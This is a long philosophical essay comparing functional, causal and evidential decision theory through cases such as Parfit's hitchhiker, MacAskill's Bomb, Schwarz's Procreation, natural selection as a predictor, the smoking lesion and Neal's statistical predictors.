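The principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, which MacAskill proposed in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, seems to rule out paying, because the agent is certain that it is in the city and that walking away leaves it $10,000 richer. Soares denies that an agent who pays gives up a sure gain. He thinks a hitchhiker who imagines keeping the money in the city is counting an impossible outcome, as a CDT agent does when it imagines defecting while its twin cooperates. On his account, both sides want the best available outcome and disagree only about which outcomes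 are available.

Soares starts by noting that if the driver is never wrong and has brought the agent to the city, the agent will pay. The description of the problem therefore already implies the agent's choice, and refusing to pay would make the description false. He illustrates the difficulty with an offer: you may have a cookie or a bonk on the head, and you are going to choose the bonk. Taking the cookie would contradict the offer, so you can't assume that you would end up with a cookie. Whoever makes the offer has to tell you what happens if you contradict it. You should take the cookie if contradicting the offer would get you two cookies, but take the bonk if it would mean dying alone in the desert.

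In the hitchhiker problem, Soares thinks we already know the answer, because the driver leaves anyone who would not pay to die in the desert. An agent that imagines walking away without paying should therefore imagine having died there, and so it should pay. He grants that it is weird to picture this while remembering the drive to the city. But the agent did not ask to see a consequence of its choice before choosing, and he thinks it is not the agent's job to make the story consistent. He adds that nobody will ever find a person who refused to pay after the driver predicted them correctly and took them to the city.

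The last step is open to doubt. Three claims conflict: the driver predicted correctly, the agent is in the city, and the agent does not pay. To imagine not paying, the agent has to drop one of the other two. Soares drops the claim that the agent is in the city, while a CDT agent drops the claim that the driver predicted correctly. The description covers what the driver does with people she expects not to pay, but not what has happened if someone she expected to pay walks away. So the cookie example shows that the agent needs an answer, but not that Soares has the right one. A defender of CDT can add that a driver who never makes a mistake could still have made one, so the agent may be able to walk away even though it will not.

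Carlsmith foresaw that someone who had complained about the guaranteed payoff might now say that Soares is wrong about what would happen if the agent did not pay, and that this is worse than having strange views about rationality. Soares agreed that this new objection would be a proper one, but he regards the complaint about guaranteed payoffs as a misunderstanding.

His reasoning is easier to accept when the agent cannot see the fact it has to suppose false. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes a case in which Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. He has already fixed where he will wait, based on a prediction of where you will be. If you go elsewhere, you will live forever, which you value at $1,000. You can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo for free, or you can pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If you die on Olympus, you get to talk to the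 gods, which is worth $1,501 to you.

| You go to | Death waits in Aleppo | Death waits in Damascus | Death waits on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is waiting, either city is better for you than Olympus, so a CDT agent never climbs. If Death's predictions are perfect, it dies in one of the cities and gets nothing. An FDT agent considers only the outcomes in which Death has predicted correctly, so it climbs and gets $500. The CDT agent rejects the climb because it compares it with $1,000 that nobody ever collects. But the hitchhiker can see the city, while you cannot see where Death is waiting, so this example does not establish that the hitchhiker may reason as if the city were not there.

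Ordinary language allows two readings of a claim about what would happen if an agent made a given choice. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers an agent who is looking at an empty Box B and asks what would happen if the agent took only that box. The natural answer is that the agent would get an empty box. Following the philosopher Terry Horgan, Schwarz allows that there can also be a "backtracking" reading when the predictor is very reliable. On this reading, one reasons from the supposed act back to what must have come before it, and concludes that the agent would have found a million dollars. The sentence "If I had not paid, I would have died in the desert" can therefore be true on one reading and false on the other. The two sides disagree about which reading should guide a choice.

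On the backtracking reading, if the person's algorithm returned "both boxes", Prometheus would probably never have made anyone to face them. This can sound as if a person might choose to become unreal, but no existing person turns into a hypothetical one. One of Schwarz's readers passed on an argument by dxu, a LessWrong user, that someone facing blackmail may be either a real person or a hypothetical version of that person, and that their decision whether to pay determines which. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He is surely right, but FDT doesn't depend on his being wrong.

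### Drivers who make mistakes

Soares handles imperfect drivers by splitting the problem into cases. Suppose the driver has a 95% chance of reasoning correctly about the agent and a 5% chance of blundering, in which case her prediction is no better than a coin toss. She is then right 95% + 2.5% = 97.5% of the time. If she reasons correctly, an agent that would walk away dies in the desert. If she blunders, the agent's choice has no bearing on her prediction, and an agent that reaches the city should keep its money. Soares maintains that CDT, EDT and his own view all combine such cases in the same way, so any disagreement with him must be about the driver who reasons correctly, a case he thinks he has already dealt with.

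He presents this as a theorem about decision problems in general, but says only that he has jotted down what looks like a proof, which no computer has checked. Carlsmith doubted that one can always replace a predictor who is right a certain percentage of the time with a mixture of a perfect predictor and a random one. Soares agreed, but said the replacement works in most simple problems, where it matters only whether the predictor is right, not why.

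To see what his method recommends, let L be the value of surviving, before any payment. If the driver reasons correctly, a policy of paying is better by L − $10,000. If she blunders, the agent reaches the city half the time, so a policy of paying costs $5,000 on average. The advantage of paying is

0.95 × (L − $10,000) − 0.05 × $5,000 = 0.95L − $9,750

and the agent should pay if its life is worth more than about $10,263.

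This sum uses the probabilities from before the ride, but the agent knows more at the cash machine. An agent that is going to pay can raise its confidence that the driver reasoned correctly to 0.95 / 0.975, or about 97.4%. An agent that is going to walk away can be certain that the driver reasoned incorrectly, because otherwise she would have left it behind. Carlsmith suggested a reply of this kind, in which the hitchhiker may say, "If I don't pay, then this is the case in which I shouldn't pay, so I won't." An agent that walks away shows that the driver was wrong, and it is still alive.

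Soares answered that an agent can reason like this consistently, but it will regret being such an agent. It expects to die in any future hitchhiker problem, so it would pay beforehand to rewrite itself, and it is easy to blackmail. His main objection is that such an agent treats the driver's accuracy as something its own algorithm controls. He gives another version of the cookie offer, in which someone has tossed a coin that is 99.9999% likely to come up "bonk" and tells you that your choice matches the coin. Nothing connects you with the coin, so if you reach for the cookie, you will very probably contradict the offer, and you still need to know what happens if you do. Soares thinks it would be odd for this need to disappear as soon as the probability of a contradiction drops slightly below 1.

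His point about control is plausible if we ask whether the driver's method was reliable instead of whether her prediction was correct, since she would have used the same method whatever the agent's algorithm returned. Carlsmith proposed this change, and Soares accepted it. But walking away would still be conclusive evidence that she blundered, and the agent has to ignore this evidence when it compares its options. Carlsmith was unsure that it should, and was reminded of the smoking lesion, where he also doubts that an agent should always ignore what its act reveals. A causal decision theorist can agree with Soares on this point, since a CDT agent also treats the driver's method as fixed. But the CDT agent denies that walking away would have left it in the desert, even if she reasoned correctly. The division into cases answers Carlsmith's reply, at least for people who share Soares's idea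 of control, but it gives no new argument against CDT.

When a predictor is fallible, FDT's recommendation depends on how the predictor errs. A reader named James used this point to correct Schwarz's complaint that an FDT agent would refuse to pay a blackmailer $1. Suppose that exposure would cost the victim $100,000, and that in a fraction q of cases the blackmailer makes the demand without considering how the victim will respond. A policy of paying costs $1, while refusing costs q × $100,000 on average, so FDT favours paying whenever q is above 1 in 100,000. Schwarz accepted this dependence on how the blackmailer errs, but pointed out that FDT still recommends refusing if the blackmailer is reliable enough.

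### A bomb in plain view

In MacAskill's Bomb case, an agent that reasons like this can lose far more than $10,000. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and you will burn slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you to predict your choice, and she put a bomb in Left only if she expected you to take Right. Her failure rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying she expected you to take Right. You have a happy life, you are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

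FDT recommends taking Left because if your algorithm returned "Left", it would also have done so in the simulation, and there would be no bomb. CDT and EDT both favour paying $100 for Right. MacAskill considers FDT's recommendation much more implausible than the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT. The case has the same structure as the hitchhiker's, since taking Left would show that the prediction was wrong.

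*Defending Functional Decision Theory* accepts the recommendation to take Left. It values the agent's life at $1 million, so a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of 10⁻²⁴ × $1,000,000 = $10⁻¹⁸, while taking Right costs $100. Left is better ex ante unless a life is worth more than $10²⁶. The essay answers the objection that you can see the bomb by saying this is as irrelevant as the fact that the hitchhiker is already in town. It argues that you should not treat the prediction as fixed, because the predictor's model of you has already made whatever decision you make now.

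On Abram Demski's account, given in reply to MacAskill, the person who takes Left admits that there is a bomb and follows the best policy anyway. He compares the person who sees the bomb to a gambler who has lost a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one and now complains that the bet was irrational. He also points out that one can draw Bomb as an ordinary game tree that includes the predictor's possible error. The strategy with the best expected result includes taking Left, and finding it involves no impossible suppositions. But a gambler who has lost has no decision left to make, whereas the person in front of the boxes can still pay $100 and live. Whether to keep to the policy at that point is the old dispute about whether to score choices from before or after the observation.

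Bomb also differs from the hitchhiker problem in how often FDT agents face the choice that leaves them worse off, which may explain why many people would pay the driver but not take Left. An agent that pays the driver usually reaches the city, so FDT agents often have to pay. FDT agents take Left in Bomb, so they have only one chance in a trillion trillion of seeing a bomb. This makes the policy's expected loss tiny, but it doesn't reduce the harm to an agent that does see one.

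A reader of *Defending Functional Decision Theory* asked whether the predictor had foreseen what you would do after reading her note. If the note always reports what she expects you to do after reading it, an agent that always does the opposite will prove her wrong, so she cannot be nearly infallible about everyone. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* removes this problem by making both boxes transparent and having the predictor, now Omega, predict what you would do if you saw a bomb in Left. He puts a bomb there only if he expects you to respond by taking Right. Even an agent determined to defy him can then be predictable, since he only has to foresee how it would respond to seeing a bomb in Left.

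Given Omega's error rate, an agent that would take Left on seeing a bomb has a 10⁻²⁴ chance of seeing one, but once it does, the chance that Omega has made a mistake is 1. Both figures are correct; *Defending Functional Decision Theory* uses the first, and MacAskill's argument relies on the second. Someone resolved to take Left might also infer from the bomb that they are almost certainly a simulation, but the dispute would remain if Omega had predicted their choice without simulating anyone.

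An example that Schwarz developed from a reader's suggestion shows that the disagreement does not depend on extreme stakes. On Monday, Alice gives Fred $20. On Friday, she asks for $9 back and convinces him that she would have given him only $10 if she had concluded that FDT recommends refusing this request. If Fred follows FDT, he returns the money because he reasons that he will have $11 if he does and $10 if he doesn't, even though he has $20 in his wallet. The reader asked whether Fred is supposed to hallucinate a smaller amount when he considers keeping the money. The reader also suspected that one-boxing seems right in Newcomb's problem partly because the story resembles childhood tales about greed.

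### Supposing that an algorithm returns something else

Schwarz thinks defenders of FDT should always state its suppositions in terms of what the algorithm returns, never in terms of what the agent does. In a blackmail case, an FDT agent favours refusing because of a scenario in which nobody blackmails it and it therefore never refuses. That scenario can't be what would happen if the agent refused, because the agent doesn't refuse in it. The same difficulty arises in the Prometheus case.

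However, a supposition about the algorithm is a counterpossible, and nobody has a full theory of counterpossibles. Soares and Levinstein argue that the cases in their paper do not require a full theory, because on any acceptable theory all copies of an algorithm would change their output together.

Schwarz doubts that a satisfactory theory is available. When mathematicians prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. In such a proof, whatever follows from the supposition counts as what would be the case, but everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT's suppositions worked the same way, supposing that the algorithm returned "both boxes" would imply that Box B was empty and also that it contained a million dollars and a round square. MacAskill similarly struggles to imagine a world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Either mathematics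 as a whole would be different or every statement would be true. Since the laws of nature depend on mathematics, he ends up imagining a world with no atoms and nothing of value.

One of Schwarz's readers showed that such reasoning quickly leads to a contradiction. Suppose a CDT agent sees $1,000,000 in Box B, even though the predictor cannot err. The agent can prove that taking both boxes would bring $1,001,000, because it sees the million. It can also prove that taking both boxes would bring $1,000, because a CDT agent takes both and the predictor must therefore have left Box B empty. The two sums would then have to be equal. The reader took this as a reason to ignore such situations when comparing decision theories. But an FDT agent cannot ignore every contradiction, because it compares its options by supposing outputs that its algorithm does not return.

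Schwarz also doubts that the agent's beliefs under such a supposition still obey the laws of probability. Under those laws, someone who is certain of some statements must be certain of everything they entail. The agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, since otherwise it could not calculate anything. But basic arithmetic may entail the algorithm's actual output, and the agent is supposing a different output. His doubt matters because Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce carries over to FDT. The theorem derives the rule of maximising expected utility from more basic conditions on preference, and it assumes that an agent's beliefs still obey the laws of probability when the agent supposes that it performs an act.

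Demski thinks logical induction partly answers this. The method assigns something like probabilities to mathematical statements without requiring certainty about everything that follows from known facts. But researchers have so far used it only to define suppositions that work more like EDT's than like FDT's. Demski says the remaining difficulty would be damning if another approach could avoid it. He once argued that no approach could, because physics is mathematics, so even CDT's suppositions about physical events are suppositions about mathematics. He withdrew the argument after a reader replied that one can change a physical system's state and calculate what follows, even though the change breaks a physical law.

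A further problem is what to hold fixed when supposing that an algorithm returns something different. An algorithm has no date or place, so this is unlike supposing that a particular event went differently. An agent that considers what would follow if its algorithm refused to pay the driver may also have to suppose that the algorithm would take both transparent boxes. If so, as Schwarz points out, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

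A reader of Schwarz's essay described an aircraft with three identical autopilots and a circuit that follows the majority. An FDT agent in the place of one autopilot, considering whether to move a control surface, would suppose that all three move it. But the algorithm has already run many times in nearly identical conditions. If the agent also supposes that it gave the same command on all those occasions, the supposition conflicts with the instrument readings. The reader thought that FDT would crash the plane. Schwarz did not see why, since an agent can consider what would happen if something it knows to be false were true. He found a related case more perplexing for CDT, in which three human pilots fly by majority vote using the same data. Each can expect the other two to agree, so CDT may give them the wrong advice about when to abandon the flight.

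Schwarz suggests a less exotic supposition: "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem." Some possible agents choose A, even if they do not follow FDT, so supposing this leads to no contradiction. He sees no reason for Yudkowsky and Soares to hold fixed that the agent follows FDT. With this supposition, the hitchhiker can still reason that the driver would have abandoned someone who was not going to pay, and the person facing the boxes can still reason that Prometheus would have rejected someone who was going to take both.

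The suggestion has a drawback that Schwarz does not discuss. If I were a different kind of agent, there seems to be no reason to think that a twin on a distant planet, who came to share my algorithm by coincidence, would be different too. Supposing that the shared algorithm has a different output applies to both of us, which may be why Yudkowsky and Soares prefer it. Schwarz's version also leaves open what else about a person would be different if they were another kind of agent. He does not claim that it makes FDT correct.

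Yudkowsky and Soares counter that CDT also relies on the impossible, because a CDT agent imagines its act changing while its decision function stays the same. Schwarz replies that the agent need not imagine this. In the scenario where the agent takes one box, its decision function returns "one box" and the predictor has made either a different prediction or a mistake. This reply works for any predictor who could have been wrong. CDT then needs only possible suppositions, which is an advantage over FDT's impossible ones, but this does not show that CDT's suppositions are the right ones to act on.

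### Searching for proofs

Proof-based versions of UDT replace the question of what an impossible world would be like with a question about what the agent can prove. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that receives two programs, E for the environment and A for the agent inside it. It also receives a list of outcomes, from best to worst, and a list of policies. Starting with the best outcome, it takes each policy in turn and searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, of

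A() = π → E() = o

which means that if the agent's program returns policy π, the environment's program produces outcome o. The procedure returns the first policy for which it finds such a proof. If it finds none for any outcome, it returns the first policy on the list.

Their own example is a form of blackmail, but the procedure is just as easy to follow with the perfect driver. The best outcome is to reach the city and keep the money, but neither policy leads to it, because an agent that would pay loses the money and one that would not pay stays in the desert. The next best outcome is to reach the city and pay. The agent can prove that a policy of paying leads to this, so the procedure returns "pay". An agent in the city doesn't have to imagine being in the desert, because the procedure determines how to respond to the city without assuming that the agent is there. The procedure also needs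 no list of the agent's copies, since a proof about the environment must account for them anyway.

The arrow in the formula is the ordinary "if ... then" of logic, which makes a statement true whenever its first part is false. This brings back Schwarz's worry about contradictions. Suppose the policies High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the agent's program always returns Low. One can then prove in arithmetic that the agent does not return Med. It follows that if the agent returns Med, it gets 3, so the procedure may pick Med as the best policy although it is worth only 2.

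The procedure does better when it is the agent's own program. If it could prove that it would not return a certain policy, it could also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome. It would then return that policy, contradicting the first proof. So if arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists, and the procedure returns the best policy for which it can prove an outcome. Soares and Fallenstein credit this result to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. They do not think it removes the underlying puzzle, since it doesn't explain what it would mean for a program that always returns Low to return High. They also wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

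Even with this repair, the procedure defines a good choice but is not a practical method, since no computer can decide in every case whether a proof exists. It may also fail if other agents in the environment are searching for proofs about it. An agent that uses it can also do badly against a less capable opponent. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars; otherwise, both get nothing. The human reasons that UDT is a powerful predictor and writes 9. The UDT agent foresees this and writes 1.

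The procedure also works only where a policy guarantees an outcome, so it cannot yet handle a Prometheus who sometimes errs. To handle chance, it would have to calculate expected utilities conditional on the agent returning a certain policy. This brings back a problem with EDT, because the condition has probability zero if a deterministic agent does not return that policy. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would fail if an algorithm returned something other than its actual output, and how the failure would affect other algorithms, but they are unsure whether these questions have meaningful answers. Soares and Levinstein add that FDT needs an account of when two different algorithms are similar enough for a change in one to carry over to the other. Without one, nobody can say how much a prediction based on a rough model of a person depends on what that person chooses.

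## Whether parents, evolution and statistical predictors depend on the choice

Some real parents resemble Prometheus. In the discussion of *You're in Newcomb's Box*, HonoreDB supposes that plenty of people have parents who had good reason to expect them to turn out a certain way and would not have had them otherwise. Most people came into existence less deliberately, and their distant ancestors had no idea who they would be. How the parent or the process worked determines whether an FDT agent should think of a parent's decision, or the long history of natural selection, as depending on its choice.

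### Grandfathers

In the case Nesov mentions, a grandfather will have children only if his grandchildren will one-box. Suppose he predicts their choice by working through the reasoning a grandchild would use. If that reasoning led to taking both boxes, he would reach the same answer and remain childless. His decision then depends on the grandchild's choice just as Prometheus's does. A more ordinary grandfather would know almost nothing about people two generations away and might assume that they would take after him. He would then make the same forecast whatever a grandchild's algorithm returned. If a grandchild changed their mind about Newcomb's problem after reading a book, his forecast would be wrong, but the grandchild would still exist.

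Nesov's case resembles the grandfather paradox, in which a time traveller kills their own grandfather before he has had children, but it lacks the paradox's contradiction. The traveller's influence is causal, and if the killing succeeds, the traveller never exists and nobody is there to do the killing. Nesov's grandfather only needs to know what a grandchild *would* do, and he can work that out even if he never has one. He can therefore dislike the answer and stay childless without contradiction.

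### A father who faced the same choice

An ancestor's decision might also depend on a descendant's without the ancestor predicting anything. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz gives a case called Procreation, in which a man is deciding whether to have children. The man knows that having them would make his life miserable, but he values existing very highly, even in misery. He also has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a good chance that the man would not exist, so Schwarz concludes that FDT recommends having them.

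Let p be the chance that the father ran the same algorithm as the son, m the value of a miserable life with children, and h the value of a childless life. We count never having existed as 0, though as we have seen, this is open to dispute. Suppose that a father who ran a different algorithm had children anyway.

| The algorithm returns | Father ran it (p) | Father did not (1 − p) | Expected value |
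|---|---|---|---|
| "have children" | m | m | m |
| "have none" | 0 | h | (1 − p)h |

FDT therefore recommends having children if m is greater than (1 − p)h. If, for illustration, m is 20, h is 100 and p is 0.9, then having children is worth 20 and having none is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the FDT agent has children. But the son already exists, and for him a childless life would be worth 100. A CDT agent compares 100 with 20 and has none. Since the condition is equivalent to h − m < ph, FDT can require the son to give up any amount less than a fraction p of the value of a childless life.

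Schwarz uses the case to argue against one defence of FDT. A disposition to refuse blackmailers benefits an agent by keeping them away. The son's disposition gives him no such benefit, because his father decided first, without considering what the son would do. Only a shared algorithm links the two decisions, as with the twins.

In a later comment, Schwarz says he can't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in such cases. There may be one if we compare whole families. Suppose every member of a family faces this choice. If they follow CDT, the first member has a life worth 100 and the family ends there. If they follow FDT, each life is worth only 20, but six generations add up to 120. The average life is still better under CDT, so the comparison again depends on whether we add up the value of the lives or average it.

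Two of Schwarz's readers doubt that the case is coherent. One, artifax, assumes that each father has children if and only if his son would. The son has children because he would otherwise not exist, his father did so for the same reason, and so on back through the generations. But the first ancestor had no such reason, so he would have remained childless and none of the others would exist. The other, James, objects that the father's own existence did not depend on his choice, so he would have had no reason to accept a miserable life. If he did have children, his choice must have differed from his son's in some way that breaks the link between them.

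Schwarz replies to artifax that the link was never meant to be certain, and he replies to James that the son only has *reason to believe* that his father faced the same choice. The second reply seems to answer both objections. What an algorithm returns depends on what the agent believes. If the father also believed that his own father had faced this choice, he had the same reason as his son to have children, whether or not the belief was true. The line can begin with someone whose belief was false. James is right, though, that a father without that belief faced a different problem, so p should be low in that case.

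### Whether Procreation is a fair test

In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn accepts that FDT agents have worse lives than CDT agents in Procreation, but blames the way Schwarz set up the problem. Heighn values a childless life at $1,000,000 and a life with children at $100,000, and assumes a 99% chance that father and son choose alike. For an FDT agent, having children is worth 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000 and having none is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. The CDT agent's father follows FDT, a different algorithm, and had children whatever the agent chooses, so the agent can get the full $1,000,000. (Heighn puts the CDT agent's lead at $990,000, but these figures give $901,000.) Heighn concludes that the two agents face different problems and that the FDT agent picks the best option available to it.

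One could also make the father a CDT agent. An FDT agent would then remain childless and live happily. A CDT agent would also choose to have no children, but its father would have chosen the same, so the agent would almost certainly never exist. Heighn therefore proposes a modified case, Procreation*, in which the father followed the agent's "very decision procedure", whichever one that is. All agents now face the same problem. FDT agents exist and are miserable, while CDT agents almost certainly don't exist, and Heighn counts this as a win for FDT.

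A reader objected that the person making the choice already exists. The reader thought that to call this a win, Heighn would have to argue that people should care how many branches of reality contain them, which is arguably just a matter of preference. Heighn replied that if he exists and always chooses as his father did, he will have children and is not a CDT agent. On this view, the decision procedure runs first in the father and then perhaps again in the son, so the question "Should I procreate?" is misleading because the person asking it may not exist.

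This reply relies on a perfect match between father and son, which means that no childless CDT agent ever exists and the comparison is between a miserable person and nobody. If the match is imperfect, a few CDT agents do exist, and each has a better life than any FDT agent. Procreation* gives everyone the same problem, but it cannot settle whether the CDT agents who never exist count as losers.

In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid answers the charge of unfairness by arguing that FDT agents could do better in the original case if they followed CDT and remained childless. Heighn objects that the agents could choose only whether to have children, not which theory to follow. Omnizoid maintains that people who take CDT's advice are happy and people who take FDT's advice are miserable. Both are right about different comparisons. A son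 who follows FDT and a son who follows CDT would be equally happy if both existed and neither had children. But they were not equally likely to exist, and omnizoid disregards this difference.

One of omnizoid's readers suggested using Parfit's hitchhiker instead, because everyone faces the same problem there. Omnizoid agreed that this would work, except that the hitchhiker, unlike the son, can prepare for the choice.

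### Natural selection

After Prometheus, HonoreDB's essay turns to natural selection, which has shaped everyone and which the essay calls Azathoth, after a god in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. People say that eyebrows exist to keep sweat out of the eyes. Taken literally, this explains an earlier event by a later use. HonoreDB suggests that one-boxers should take such explanations literally, since they already think that Box B contains a million dollars *because* they are going to leave Box A. By the same reasoning, a person exists because they are going to have many children. HonoreDB describes this as a trade in which a person has children in exchange for existing.

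If this is right, anyone who one-boxes should also try to have as many descendants as possible, even by cheating or murder where that would help. HonoreDB finds this repugnant and recommends weighing a reduced chance of having existed against everything else one values. The essay ends by asking readers to refute the argument.

Many of them replied that natural selection makes no predictions and contains no model of the person or computation resembling theirs. It only leaves behind the descendants of those who reproduced. One reader pointed out that creating what one expects to work differs from removing what has failed. HonoreDB had anticipated something like this objection in the essay and asked whether one-boxers would change their minds if a physical law, instead of a predictor, determined what went into the boxes. In the comments, HonoreDB added a version in which Omega finds the past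 player who most resembles you and fills Box B if that player one-boxed.

Another reader calculated that, in this version, if there is a 95% chance that you will choose as the similar player did, one-boxing has an expected value of $950,000, the same as with a predictor who is right 95% of the time. An EDT agent would make this calculation. An FDT agent also needs to know why the two players tend to agree. If they ran the same algorithm, the money depends on what that algorithm returns, but it may not if they merely grew up in the same town.

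The same reader thought that natural selection differs in an important way, because you exist and so can be certain that your parents had children, and nothing you decide can make that less certain. HonoreDB answered, correctly, that by this reasoning you should also take both boxes whenever you can see the million. An objection that starts from one's own existence works equally well against Prometheus, so it doesn't show that natural selection is a special case.

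The lack of a prediction is a better reason to treat natural selection differently, but it doesn't fully answer the argument. Even if natural selection modelled nobody, some of your ancestors may have decided whether to have children by running your algorithm. The argument then becomes a longer version of Procreation, and the same formula applies if p is the chance that at least one of your ancestors did so. If p is 1%, FDT can require you to give up at most 1% of the value of a childless life. This roughly fits HonoreDB's advice to make sacrifices but not to worship.

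However, a person has many ancestors. If 100 of them each had an independent 1% chance of having run the algorithm, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But the chances are surely not independent, because they all depend on whether people in earlier centuries thought about children in this way. HonoreDB's readers gave several reasons to think that they did not.

One reader remarked that you cannot trade in this way with your past self from before you had heard of such trades, or with ancestors who had never heard of them. This reader would have taken the argument very seriously on a planet where conditions stay almost exactly the same for an unimaginable number of generations and nobody can pass messages to their descendants. Another reader compared the case to voting, where you learn about other voters from your own decision only to the extent that you don't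 already know how they will vote, and usually you know a good deal. This reader allowed that a person who acted on considerations simple enough for their ancestors to have shared might have some control of this kind, but thought such control would be rare and weak.

It is also unclear what the ancestors were deciding. One reader suggested that, for most of human history, passing on one's genes depended on gaining status and having a lot of sex. If so, a person could do what their ancestors did and still use contraception. Another asked whether one should copy the behaviour that gave one's ancestors many children or do whatever would produce the most children now. HonoreDB feared that the answer might be both. But if the argument works only through shared decisions, it can favour only copying the ancestors' behaviour, since no ancestor's decision depended on what would produce the most children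 today.

### The smoking lesion

One of HonoreDB's readers argued that the evolutionary case has the same structure as the smoking lesion, where smoking is a sign of the lesion but does not cause it. On this view, resisting one's evolved drives is like smoking, and genes that encourage resistance are like the lesion. Someone who resists may learn that they carry genes that made their existence less likely, but giving in would not change their genes. So a theory that recommends both one-boxing and smoking, as FDT does, need not recommend having more children.

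Another reader thought the two cases differ. The lesion produces an urge, and once you have noticed the urge, your decision gives you no further evidence about the lesion. Genes that affect reproduction may influence the whole process of deciding, in which case the final decision is itself evidence about the genes. Defenders of EDT use the point about the lesion in the tickle defence, which says that an EDT agent who feels a desire for cigarettes already has the evidence of the lesion and may as well smoke.

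Neal describes a lesion that the tickle defence cannot handle. Suppose everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless. People with the lesion tend to follow a rule such as CDT, which tells them to smoke, and people without it tend to follow a rule that tells them to abstain. No prior urge indicates who has the lesion, so the decision itself is evidence of it, and EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal would still smoke. He argues by analogy that if people who reason well got cancer more often than people who reason badly, perhaps because one gene affects both, nobody would think they could avoid cancer by reasoning badly.

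FDT should give the same answer as Neal here, because a lesion does not run the rule a person follows, even if it influences which rule that is. The same is true of a gene that disposes people to remain childless, unless the ancestors who carried it decided by the same reasoning.

Schwarz's alternative way of stating FDT's suppositions gives a less clear answer. If I suppose that I am the *kind of agent* who abstains from smoking, I may also have to suppose that I lack the lesion, since people of that kind usually do. An agent who reasoned this way would give up smoking, and might even have more children in the Azathoth case.

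### Predictors who sort people into groups

A predictor could also rely on statistics alone, and Neal describes how someone with enough money who was willing to deceive people could do this today. The predictor divides people into groups by facts such as where they were born, how tall they are and whether they have studied philosophy. She needs to know how often the members of each group take one box. Asking them would be unreliable, so she uses fake evidence of her accuracy to persuade a sample from each group that they are in a real Newcomb problem, and watches what they do. If her real accuracy is lower than she claimed, she starts again with a lower claim, and repeats this until the two agree.

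In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor always predicts the more common choice in a person's group, she correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. She can make these rates equal by predicting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for about 14% of the larger group, chosen at random. She then correctly predicts 77% of each. EDT recommends taking one box whenever her accuracy is above 50.05%, so it disagrees with CDT here.

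A choice gives participants information, however, only if they are unsure what group they are in or how its members behave. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, meant to make two-boxers look foolish, in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, she takes both boxes, and she finds Box B empty. Because she knows that nearly all her fellow students take both boxes, she can work out beforehand that Box B is empty, so her choice gives her no further information.

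To show why they should take both boxes even then, Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor is somehow right 80% of the time. She may be using church membership, library loans or bowling scores. Each of these could share a cause with how people choose, but once any such connection is spelled out, taking both boxes is clearly better. Neal argues that if it is better on every possible account, it is also better for someone who doesn't know which account is true. He thinks this is harder to see than in the smoking lesion case because there are so many possible connections to imagine.

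John Pollock argued similarly about a predictor who reads a single gene. He claimed that you should take both boxes once you learn which variant of the gene you have, so you should also take both before you learn it. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, replies that these are two different problems, because your choice is a sign of what is in the box only until you know the variant. He thinks assuming otherwise begs the question against EDT. His reply shows that Neal's argument will not persuade a committed follower of EDT, but it gives FDT agents no reason to one-box here, because FDT does not recommend an act merely because it is a sign of a good outcome.

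### One prediction for everybody

Neal also has a simpler case, the *impersonal* Newcomb problem. The predictor makes a single prediction for a whole population. If most people in it would take one box, she puts $1,000,000 in everyone's Box B, and otherwise she leaves every Box B empty. Suppose you know that the majority is 80% but not which choice it favours. If you start out thinking the two possibilities equally likely and regard yourself as typical, then on choosing one box you should be

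(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

confident that the majority does the same. An EDT agent therefore values one box at $800,000 and both boxes at $201,000.

In the usual problem, one-boxers can ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. They can't ask that here, because either everybody finds a million dollars or nobody does. If most people one-box, the one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and the two-boxers with $1,001,000. If most people two-box, the one-boxers leave with nothing and the two-boxers with $1,000. Two-boxers are always $1,000 richer than one-boxers from the same population, even though each two-boxer expects to be poor and each one-boxer expects to be rich.

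FDT will often recommend taking both boxes here too. The prediction depends on what other people chose, and most of them presumably did not run the agent's algorithm. Those who did would have chosen differently if it had returned something else, but with a majority of 80%, they could have changed the majority only if they made up more than 30% of the population. Changing the majority is worth $1,000,000 and taking only one box costs $1,000, so an FDT agent should take one box only if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that people who share its algorithm determine the majority. This seems unlikely in a random selection of adults in Toronto, one of Neal's examples, but it would be nearly certain in a town full of people who follow FDT.

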